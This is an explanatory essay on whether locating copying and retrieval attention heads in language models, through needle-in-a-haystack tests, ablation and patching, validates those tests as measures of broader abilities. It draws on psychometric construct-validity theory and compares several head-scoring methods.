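# Whether locating a behaviour in model components validates benchmarks for other behaviours

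## Attention heads, copying tests and the inference from one behaviour to another

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, liken the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of it is localisation, which means attributing a behaviour of a model to particular components. Some of the best-known components that researchers have located in language models copy text from the model's input.

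Researchers usually find copying components with a simple test, such as hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model to retrieve it. Explanations of harder behaviours, such as reasoning over documents or getting facts right, then cite the same components. This can lead people to defend the simple test as a measure of the harder behaviours. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the components work and what a test score can represent.

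### From a sentence to next-token scores

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates copying with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ..." A language model scores every possible continuation, and most readers would expect "sat" to score highest here.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "Ralph" is often a single token when it has a space in front of it, but at the start of a paragraph it breaks into "R" and "alph". The cat text can be treated as nine tokens, seven for the first sentence with its full stop and then "The" and "cat" again.

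For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each of the nine positions has its own residual stream, which starts as the vector for the token at that position. Every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reads from the stream and adds its result to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it the model's main "information highway". The stream does no processing itself, but what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it.

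Transformers alternate feed-forward layers with attention layers. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately and, by Elhage and colleagues' count, hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so explaining a model through attention alone leaves out a great deal. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that run in parallel. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) examines open models including Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

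A head has two halves. The query-key half, or QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The output-value half, or OV circuit, determines what the head passes on from there. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of a head at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV (summed over all positions j up to and including i)

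where xⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j, W_OV is a matrix that the model learned in training, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to position j. The weights at position i come from the QK half:

aᵢ = softmax(xᵢ W_QK Xᵀ / √d)

Here X is the matrix of stacked vectors for all positions up to i, W_QK is another learned matrix, and d is the size of the head. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head adds its output to the stream at position i.

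Since the two matrices are separate, a head's attention does not show what it passes on. A head could attend to "sat" and pass on only that the verb is in the past tense. Elhage and colleagues report heads roughly like this, which carry over some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position, the second "cat", by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, the logit of "sat" is too. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Ferrando and colleagues write it as the sum of one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original vector. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a single head directly raised or lowered the logit of "sat". The head's term does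 not include its indirect effect through later components that use its output.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and worked out one way a model can arrive at "sat". The procedure uses two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into the stream at each position, so the stream at "sat" records that "cat" came before it. In the second layer, at the second "cat", the QK half of an induction head matches the current token to this record at "sat". Its OV half then raises the logit of "sat". If the model outputs "sat", the same procedure can then produce "on" and the rest of the sentence. Researchers use the word circuit for a small set of components and their connections, like this pair, that they consider responsible for a behaviour.

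The procedure doesn't depend on cats or on English, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, learned patterns about which words tend to follow which don't help the model.

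Retrieval heads were identified with a different test, the needle-in-a-haystack test (or needle test), which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, a documentation page for a benchmarking tool, reproduces his procedure. The tester places a random fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), asks the model for it, and repeats this with the needle at different depths and with texts of different lengths. In Bayram's simple version, the needle reads "The secret passphrase is", followed by five random characters, the haystack comes from public-domain books, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" No model can know the code from its training, so a correct answer has to come from the input.

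The answer in Bayram's test is also an exact copy of words in the text, so the task is literal retrieval. Suppose instead that the hidden sentence is "Ana took the night train home to Porto" and the question is which country Ana lives in. The word "Portugal" does not appear in the text, so the model has to answer from the meaning of the passage. This is non-literal retrieval.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the needle test to search for retrieval heads. One of their needles states that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. While the model writes its answer, they check every head at every token. A head counts as having copied a token if the input position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the token the model is producing. For example, when the model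 produces "sandwich", a head has copied it if it attends most strongly to "sandwich" in the needle. A retrieval head is one that copies a large enough share of the needle's tokens, averaged over many trials. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) takes its definition from this work.

Induction heads and retrieval heads are easy to confuse because both copy text. An induction head depends on repetition. When "cat" appears a second time, the head promotes whatever followed it the first time. A retrieval head, as Bayram describes it, copies a distant stretch of text because a question asks for it, and researchers identify it by its attention to a target they planted. Bayram adds that the two need not coincide. Some heads might still be both. Once a model has begun its answer with "The secret passphrase is", it has repeated words from the needle, and an induction head could supply the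 start of the code by pattern matching alone.

### Disabling and replacing components

An attention head may attend to the right token without affecting the answer. Researchers test for an effect by intervening in the model while it runs.

Ablation disables a component. The simplest version, which researchers who work on retrieval heads usually call masking, replaces the component's output with zeros. Another version substitutes the component's average output over many inputs. In the cat example, one would zero the induction head's output and see whether "sat" is still the model's top prediction. Neither outcome is quite conclusive. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can put the model into a state far from its normal operation, in which case a failure may reflect general disruption. They also describe self-repair, in which other components make up for the missing one, so a component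 the model does use can look dispensable.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, a researcher can record the induction head's output at the last position of a second text, "The cat slept on the mat. The cat", and insert it at the same position when running the model on the original text. If the model now gives "slept" a higher probability than "sat", the head's output carried information about which word followed "cat" the first time. This test is more precise than ablation because the replacement comes from an ordinary run of the model on an almost identical text.

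Interventions like these can test for three properties. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with that component alone. It is specific to the behaviour if other behaviours survive without it. Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others. If a model fails the needle test when a head is removed, that head may be only one of fifty required to pass, and removing it may also disrupt many other behaviours.

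### Benchmarks and constructs

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. Their example is GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Social scientists would call the reasoning ability a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon.

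The needle test has a clear task and metric, but its construct, the ability it is meant to measure, is less clear. If the construct is finding a stated sentence in a long text, the test measures it almost directly. If it is making use of long documents, the test covers only a small part of it, and somebody has to show that results on that part are informative about the rest.

### From the needle test to "factuality"

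The title of Wu and colleagues' paper says that retrieval heads explain "long-context factuality", but they identified the heads with a needle test. They also use "factuality" to mean that a model's answer is faithful to its input. With the retrieval heads masked, their model recommends going to the beach, in a fluent sentence that does not match the needle. Whether a model's statements about the world are true is a separate question, and Wu and colleagues report that the heads matter less when a model answers from what it learned in training.

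They also masked the heads while the model answered questions about news articles and while it solved problems by writing out its reasoning step by step, and they concluded that the heads matter for both tasks. They did not argue that the needle test is a good measure of those other abilities. Still, a reader who accepts the paper's title has most of what such an argument needs: the test finds the heads, the heads explain factuality, and so the test must measure factuality. *DySCO* (2026), a paper on improving long-context models, makes the narrower claim that the heads explain how models look up and copy tokens.

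Olsson and colleagues had openly made a similar inference two years earlier. They defined induction heads by literal copying, then proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the improvement in a model's predictions as its input gets longer. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and mainly correlational for large models.

Let A be the behaviour that the simple test calls for, such as repeating a needle, and B some other behaviour, such as answering a question that requires several passages of a report. Arguments of this type can involve four claims, each stronger than the one before:

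1. The component matters for A. Without its retrieval heads, the model no longer finds the needle.
2. The component also matters for B. Without the same heads, the model gets worse at questions about the report.
3. The component is the mechanism of B. The heads do the work of combining the passages, and do not merely deliver the passages to other components that combine them.
4. A test of A is therefore a valid measure of B. A model's needle score tells us how well it will answer questions about reports.

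A component that matters for behaviour A may be inactive during behaviour B, and one that matters for B may only supply an input to it. A student with broken glasses may fail an algebra exam, although eyesight is not the mechanism of algebra. Even a correct account of the mechanism in one model would not show that the copying test ranks different models correctly on B, because models that copy equally well can differ in everything else B requires.

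A component can matter for a behaviour without being its mechanism, even when only one behaviour is in question. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three open models of modest size. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating a few heads damaged the model's ability to add and subtract clock times. Information about the task could be read from the heads' activity, and restoring the leading head's activity repaired most of the damage caused by removing it. These results are consistent with a mechanism for time arithmetic. Quirke then patched the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt to see whether the model would start adding. The patch raised the score of the addition prompt's answer, but it raised the score even more in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Quirke concluded that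 the patch had carried over the general context of the prompt and not the instruction to add.

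## What makes a test valid and what evidence about mechanisms can add

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what makes a test valid. A finding such as "these heads retrieve the needle" is strong evidence of validity on one view and fairly weak evidence on another. Benchmark designers have mostly stayed out of the argument. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

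### Networks, interpretations and causes

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with tests that have no single outcome to check them against. An employer who hires workers using a test with blocks only needs the scores to predict an outcome he cares about, such as good work. A psychologist who claims that a test measures anxiety has no such outcome, because every other sign of anxiety is imperfect too. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from the system of laws in which it occurs, which they called a nomological network. Some of these laws connect the construct to things people can observe, and others connect it to other constructs.

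In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl did not think such a pattern could prove that the test measures anxiety, and they wanted testers to state a degree of validity instead of declaring a test valid.

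They also accepted evidence about mechanisms. They thought that watching people take a test was one of the best informal ways to find out what the scores depend on. If students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score may not mean they are poor at mathematics. They also cited a kind of lesion study, in which Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning. On this view, a study that masks retrieval heads and finds that needle scores fall would supply part of the evidence for the needle test's validity. Researchers would still have to show that needle scores correlate, across models, with the other scores they should correlate with and not with the rest.

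The researcher and the reader also need to have roughly the same nomological network in mind. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault only and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the person with the broader definition that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. The two senses of "factuality" cause the same problem for a reader of Wu and colleagues' masking experiment.

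In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from its scores, and he counted the social consequences of using those scores as part of validity. On this view, researchers validate particular conclusions from the needle test's scores rather than the test itself. There could be good evidence for "this model can find a stated sentence in a 200-page file" and none for "this model can review a contract", even if both conclusions are drawn from the same score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) notes that Michael Kane, who refined Messick's approach, separated observable attributes from theoretical constructs and thought that conclusions about constructs typically need a nomological network after all. Finding a stated sentence is close to an observable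 attribute, whereas reasoning is a theoretical construct.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists the evidence that testers in this tradition collect: the content of the items, the processes behind the responses, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using them. Localisation results are evidence about response processes, which shows whether the mechanisms that produce the answers are the ones the interpretation assumes. They may be most useful when they go against an interpretation. If a benchmark supposedly measures the ability to combine passages, but a few copying heads are enough to pass it, that interpretation is doubtful however well the scores correlate with other measures.

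Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer qualifies because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. They therefore wanted validation research to examine the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations to other attributes.

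Interpretability seems well suited to this account. Lin applies the first condition to a model that agrees with "I worry about the future", and objects that human anxiety presupposes things like a persistent self, which nobody has established for current language models. Retrieval presupposes much less, and researchers can at least point to heads that seem to do it. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Masking a head varies retrieval only within one model, whereas people mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and a process that runs in every model may not explain any of the differences between them.

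Susan Embretson (1983), in *Construct Validity*, called the two kinds of evidence construct representation and nomothetic span. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers. Nomothetic span concerns how the scores relate to other measures, and so how useful the test is for telling test takers apart. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, we know quite precisely how adults add two single digits on paper, but nearly all adults would get full marks, so their scores would vary too little to correlate much with other measures. Localisation is evidence about construct representation, but it does not show how the scores relate to other measures.

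### Whether interpretability is too fragmentary

Freiesleben concludes that interpretability can't yet make the causal account work for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to show patterns of behaviour that resemble reasoning. A defender of the causal account could cite the circuits that researchers have found to cause particular behaviours, but Freiesleben objects that these findings are fragmentary and mostly concern narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. They may partly support the idea that capabilities are real structures inside a model. To convince him, researchers would have to map internal structures robustly onto the behaviour associated with a complex capability.

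He therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. Under this account, benchmark designers should first write down how reasoning relates to other capabilities, starting from an established theory of human abilities, and then check the scores against it. For example, reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. Psychologists struggle to build rich networks of such relationships because they cannot easily test the same people on dozens of constructs, but researchers can easily run one more benchmark on the same model.

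Freiesleben is probably right about reasoning, but a validity claim concerns one test and one attribute, and the attribute can be simple. Retrieving a stated sentence is about as narrow as his examples of successful interpretability. If the claim is only that the needle test measures retrieval, researchers can identify the components that retrieve, interfere with them and see the score change. This is close to what Borsboom and colleagues asked for.

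Evidence about mechanisms can also help explain why two tests that should agree do not. Cronbach and Meehl concede that the correlation alone cannot show whether the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct is at fault, and Freiesleben sees the same difficulty for language models. Suppose that a long-document reasoning benchmark hardly correlates with other reasoning tests. If disabling copying heads sharply lowers scores on the benchmark, but disabling components that matter for the other tests has no effect on them, the benchmark probably measures copying rather than reasoning. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) uses ablation for this kind of check.

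This reply works because retrieval is a narrow ability, so it does not help defend the needle test as a measure of something as broad as reasoning over documents.

### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists know a version of the problem from brain imaging. Reverse inference, which is reasoning back from activity in a brain region to a mental process, can go wrong because one region may take part in several processes. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019) describes a researcher who finds that counting objects on a screen activates a region that another experiment has shown to be active during internal speech. These two findings are not enough to conclude that people count by talking to themselves.

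In 2006, Russell Poldrack estimated how strong such an inference is in one case. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014) reports that he used a database of imaging studies to calculate the probability that a task involved language given that Broca's area was active, and got 0.69. That is above 0.5, but Broca's area should have been a favourable case because of its long historical link to language.

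The calculation uses Bayes' rule, and it carries over to attention heads. Let C mean that a task needs copying from the input, and let H mean that removing a certain head harms performance on the task. Then

P(C | H) = P(H | C) P(C) / [P(H | C) P(C) + P(H | not C) P(not C)]

Here is an invented example. Removing the head harms 90% of the tasks that need copying and 60% of those that do not. Before the experiment, a new task is equally likely to be of either type. The experiment shows harm, so

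P(C | H) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

If removing the head harms a task, the probability that the task needs copying rises from 50% to only 60%, even though the head matters for nearly every copying task. Among 200 tasks, half of which need copying, removing the head harms 90 of the copying tasks and 60 of the others, so 60 of the 150 harmed tasks don't need copying.

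A stronger effect on copying tasks would barely raise the probability. Even if the head were essential for every one of them, the probability would rise only to about 63%. If instead removing the head harmed only 10% of the tasks that do not need copying, the probability would be 90%. Researchers therefore mostly need to test tasks that should not need the head, which those interested in copying have least reason to run. In this example, finding no harm would be more informative than finding harm, since it would lower the probability from 50% to 20%. Self-repair weakens that conclusion, though, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the extent of self-repair varies between inputs.

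The 60% figure is made up, but there are reasons to expect that removing a head would harm some unrelated tasks. Zeroing a head can disrupt the model generally, and components may have more than one function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares artificial neurons that respond to several unrelated things with what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity in the brain. Neuroscientists have argued that mixed selectivity makes the brain's representations flexible and expressive, but it also makes individual functions harder to locate.

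### Localisers and dissociations

A functional localiser is a short, simple task that neuroscientists use to find a region in each person's brain before they study that region with other tasks. They might show someone in a scanner pictures of faces and houses, mark the area that responds more to faces, and then measure that area during another task. Researchers use the needle test in the same way to find retrieval heads.

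Neuroscientists have disagreed about how far to rely on localisers. Karl Friston and colleagues (2006), in *A Critique of Functional Localisers*, objected that the method restricts attention to regions chosen in advance and that a region's response can depend on the context of measurement. They preferred to build the localising comparison into the main experiment. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues (2006), in *Divide and Conquer*, replied that the same region sits in slightly different places in different brains, so researchers need a functional way to find it when comparing people and studies.

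An attention head with a given number in one model has no natural counterpart with that number in another, so it is hard to identify comparable heads without something like the needle test. But that test shows only what a head does during the test. The same head may do something else when the model answers a legal question, so calling it a "retrieval head" there assumes what still has to be shown.

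Researchers who study brain damage often rely on dissociations. Porteus's patients show a single dissociation, since their scores fell on the maze but not on the verbal tests. This might mean that planning and verbal ability depend on different processes. It might also mean that the maze is more sensitive to any kind of damage. A double dissociation makes the second explanation much less likely. It requires another group of patients, with damage elsewhere, who do worse on the verbal tests but no worse on the maze. In a language model, a double dissociation would mean that disabling one set of heads lowers needle scores but not arithmetic scores, and disabling another set does the reverse.

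Even half of such a pattern can count against a benchmark. Suppose that disabling retrieval heads harms performance on both the needle test and questions about a report, while disabling some other components harms performance only on the questions. The needle test then does not measure what those other components contribute, so a model could be bad at that part and still get full marks.

### A shared necessary component and the wrong ranking

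How badly this can mislead is clear from a second invented example. A task has two steps. The model has to retrieve the relevant passage and then reason about it correctly. Both steps are required, and success at one does not make success at the other more likely, so

task success = retrieval success × reasoning success

| | Retrieval | Reasoning | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
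| Model Y | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Disabling retrieval in either model, X or Y, reduces its success on the task to zero. An interpretability researcher who ran this experiment would correctly conclude that both models need retrieval for the task. Yet Y is far better at the task, even though X scores higher on a retrieval test.

Y's success rate is about 1.71 times that of X. Retrieval contributes a factor of 0.98 to this ratio, slightly in X's favour, and reasoning contributes a factor of 1.75. Almost all of the difference between the models therefore comes from a step that the retrieval test does not measure. Using the retrieval test to measure reasoning fails Borsboom's second condition, because the models' reasoning could improve or worsen without changing the score.

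If the retrieval rates were instead 0.30 and 0.90 and both models reasoned about equally well, a retrieval test would rank them correctly on the task. Retrieval tests could plausibly be a decent guide to the task while many models still lose track of long inputs, and stop being one once nearly all models retrieve well. In both situations, ablation would show that models fail the task without retrieval, so we cannot use it to tell which situation we are in. That requires scores from many models on both kinds of test.

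### Four tests of a component

An ablation can show that a component is causally relevant to a behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds recover from the deficit caused by permanently destroying it. Sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so the immediate loss of song exaggerates what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to specify the operation they think a component performs and derive predictions from it. For example, if certain heads copy the needle, removing them should damage the words of the answer that come from the needle and leave the connecting words mostly intact.

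Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose four tests for whether a component is causally responsible for a behaviour. Three of them turn necessity, sufficiency and specificity into formulas:

- Necessity = 1 − (score with the component disabled) / (score of the intact model)
- Sufficiency = (score with everything except the component disabled) / (score of the intact model)
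- Specificity = (effect on the target behaviour) / (sum of the effects on the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours)

The remaining one, the interchange test, is activation patching between inputs that represent different behaviours.

Suppose a model finds the needle 90% of the time, but only 9% of the time after a researcher disables twenty heads. Those heads have a necessity score of 0.90. Barez and colleagues want a comparison with random components of matched size, so the researcher also disables twenty heads chosen at random. If the model still finds the needle 81% of the time, the random heads score 0.10, and the original twenty clearly matter more than heads in general. But the score describes one model at a time. In the example of X and Y, retrieval has a necessity score of 1 in both.

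Redundancy can hide a component's importance. Barez and colleagues warn that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours depend on several pathways. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which mice were preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity pattern soon recovered with help from the other half. When they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Someone who tested one side at a time could have concluded that neither was needed.

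A component can also be important but have a low sufficiency score. An induction head is useless without its previous-token head. Barez and colleagues call only the pair sufficient, and only in a small two-layer model. A retrieval head in a large model would need many more components, presumably including those that process the question.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, warns that patching, and so the interchange test, depends on several assumptions: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Its example is a well-known study that patched ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, without stating whether the circuit it found was complete.

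Specificity depends heavily on which control tasks are included. Suppose disabling the twenty heads lowers needle accuracy by 81 points, accuracy on questions about documents by 18 and arithmetic by 9. The needle test's specificity is its share of the total drop, 81/108, or 0.75. Without the document questions, it rises to 0.90. Someone who believes that the heads also serve document questions would expect the lower figure, but general damage to the model would lower it too. Separating the two explanations requires tasks that involve no retrieval. These tasks also show what share of tasks without copying suffer when the head is gone, the figure that greatly weakened the inference in the Bayes' rule example.

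## Identifying copying and retrieval heads from what they attend to and write

Anyone who claims that the same heads find needles and answer questions about reports must first identify the heads that find needles. Researchers do this by scoring every head in a model and keeping the highest-scoring ones. They have proposed several scoring methods, which pick out noticeably different heads.

### Induction scores on random tokens

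The usual test input for induction heads is a string of random tokens that repeats. A short one would be "fig seven under rust fig seven under rust". At the second "fig", an induction head should attend to the first "seven", because that is what followed "fig" the first time. If the string has n tokens before it repeats, the right place to attend from position i is position i − n + 1. A simple score for prefix matching is therefore

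induction score = average of aᵢⱼ over all positions i in the second copy, with j = i − n + 1

where aᵢⱼ is again the weight that the head gives to position j. If a head gives the four right positions weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, it scores 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score about 0.16 here, and close to zero on a string of several hundred tokens.

This score measures only where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, so researchers must check the OV half separately. Both checks are fairly clean on random tokens because there is only one place worth attending to and one token worth promoting, which is rarely true in real documents.

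### Scoring heads by the tokens they copy

Retrieval heads respond to a question, so Wu and colleagues score them on needle tests instead. They count the needle tokens that a head copies, in the sense that it attends to them most as the model produces them. For a single test, the score is

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle, g is the set of tokens that the head copied, and the bars stand for the number of tokens in a set. If the needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 9 of them, it scores 0.9.

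Wu and colleagues wrote three combinations of question, needle and haystack, and read the models' outputs to check that the models could not answer from what they had learned in training. They put each needle at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, which makes about 600 tests per model. A head's final score is its average over all the tests, and a head that scores above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

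In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, or roughly 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. The scores were also fairly stable after further training. A base model's scores correlated at more than 0.8 with those of its later versions, for example one adapted to longer inputs or to chat.

The threshold is lenient, since a head can pass it by copying little more than one needle token in ten. Heads with the same average score can also behave differently. One head with a score of 0.3 might copy the whole needle in 30% of the tests, while another copies the same few words every time. To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues also recorded how often a head copied at least one token. In a long-input version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads did so in every test, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 did. Weaker heads responded only in some contexts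 or to some parts of the needle, such as "in Dolores Park". A model's "retrieval heads" therefore include a small group that is always active and a larger group whose activity depends on the needle's content.

The score can also be too low or too high. A head gets no credit if it attends most to another token, even if the right token comes a close second. This can easily happen because many heads put a lot of weight on the first token of the input, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and the sink seems to take up attention that the head does not need elsewhere. A head can also get full credit for attending to "sandwich" when other heads made the model output that word, because the formula does not account for what the head itself writes.

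### Scoring what a head writes towards the answer

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) propose LOCOS, a score that depends on what a head writes. They also point to copy-suppression heads, which earlier researchers had found to work against copying. Such a head could get a high retrieval score by attending to the right word, even though it makes the model less likely to output that word.

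In their main example, the passage might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who lives in Paris. The answer, "Yuki", appears in the passage, unlike "Portugal" in the earlier example about Ana, but the model can't find it by looking for words from the question. It has to connect Paris with the Eiffel Tower first.

When the model answers, a head may attend mostly to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", because earlier layers may have added the information that this sentence is about Yuki to the residual stream at "Eiffel Tower". This adds nothing to the head's retrieval score, because "Eiffel Tower" is not the word the model is producing.

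LOCOS starts from the head's direct effect on the answer's logit. In the notation used for heads above, and again slightly simplified, the contribution from position j is

φⱼ = aⱼ × (xⱼ W_OV · u)

Here aⱼ is the weight the head gives to position j, xⱼ W_OV is what the head passes on from that position, and u is the part of the model's final matrix that produces the logit of the correct answer token. The dot product is large if xⱼ W_OV points in a similar direction to u, and zero if the two are perpendicular.

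Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads and made-up numbers. Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but what it writes has nothing to do with "Yuki", so φ is about 0. Head B gives it a weight of only 0.08, but φ is 1.3. A score based on attention alone would rank head A higher, although head B is the one that helps the model answer.

A head might also favour "Yuki" regardless of what it reads, for instance because it promotes common names. LOCOS therefore compares the needle with the rest of the text:

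LOCOS = (sum of φⱼ over the needle) − n / (N − n) × (sum of φⱼ over all other positions)

where n is the number of tokens in the needle and N the number in the whole text. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. In another invented example from Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle sits in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled down, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. Per token, the needle contributes about twenty times as much as the rest. Still, most of this head's total push towards "Yuki" comes from outside the needle, so a high score does not mean that the needle is the head's main source. The final score is an average over all the answer tokens that the model got right, in tests where its answer was mostly correct.

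For literal copying, the two scores should largely agree. Gema and colleagues show that the scores rank heads the same way if a head writes the token it attends to, the head concentrates on one position, and different tokens have clearly separate directions in the final matrix. A head that turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki" doesn't meet the first condition. They also computed the retrieval score on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions require the model to use the needle's meaning. The top head averaged 0.97 on literal needles and 0.03 on NoLiMa. A search for retrieval heads on NoLiMa with a threshold of 0.1 would probably find none, even though the models can answer many of its questions.

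It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from measuring what heads write. Gema and colleagues also tried a version that compares the needle with the rest of the text using attention weights alone. Removing the heads chosen by LOCOS did more damage than removing those chosen by this version on three of six models, about the same on two, and less on Gemma-3-27B when they removed 20 or more heads. So attention is often a decent guide to which heads matter, provided the score does not require a literal match.

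LOCOS is also limited, because it counts only direct effects. If an early head passes on "Paris" and a later feed-forward layer turns this into "France", the head scores low for the answer "France". This favours heads near the end of the model, where few layers remain to alter what they write. The highest LOCOS scores in Qwen3-8B come from layers 29 to 34 of 36, but Gema and colleagues warn against concluding that retrieval happens only there. Wu and colleagues' score also picks out heads in earlier layers.

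### Contextual heads

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, drop the requirement of a literal match in a simpler way. They add up all the attention that a head gives to the relevant passage while the model writes its answer, and divide by the length of the answer:

contextual score = (1 / |R|) × (sum of aᵢⱼ over all i in the answer and all j in the relevant passage)

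where |R| is the number of tokens in the answer. They call the heads with the highest scores contextual heads.

Their test gives Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a question and 20 documents, one of which is labelled as containing the answer. A head that attended evenly to documents of similar length would score at most 0.05, so a score of 0.1 means at least twice an even share of attention. That score is barely comparable to the 0.1 in Wu and colleagues' threshold. Of the model's 672 heads, 113 scored above 0.05, 37 above 0.1 and only 2 above 0.2.

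The scores track the model's success. The comparison covers questions the model could answer when it saw only the relevant document. With 20 documents in the context, the top contextual head gave the relevant one 29% of its attention when the model answered correctly and 11% when it failed.

Zhu and colleagues then directly changed how much the top 20 heads attended to the relevant document. Strongly increasing this attention raised accuracy from 59% to 92%, and reducing it lowered accuracy to 32%, close to the 28% the model scored without the document. Changing the attention of a few randomly chosen heads in the same way made little difference.

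They conclude that contextual heads control the model's overall attention. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because they measured how these heads affect the answers, not how they affect the attention of other heads. They also used the labels to steer attention to the right document. They then used labelled examples to learn fixed vectors that increase attention to relevant text when added inside the QK half of these heads. With these vectors and no labels for the new questions, accuracy reached only 67%, although they caution that this result is not directly comparable with the one from steering with labels. The heads clearly matter for using the right document, but this doesn't show that they identify which document is right.

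### How far the detectors agree

Zhu and colleagues compared their list with a list of retrieval heads in the same model. Only 5 of the top 20 heads were on both. The small overlap may not be surprising, since one score measures copying a word and the other measures attending to a document.

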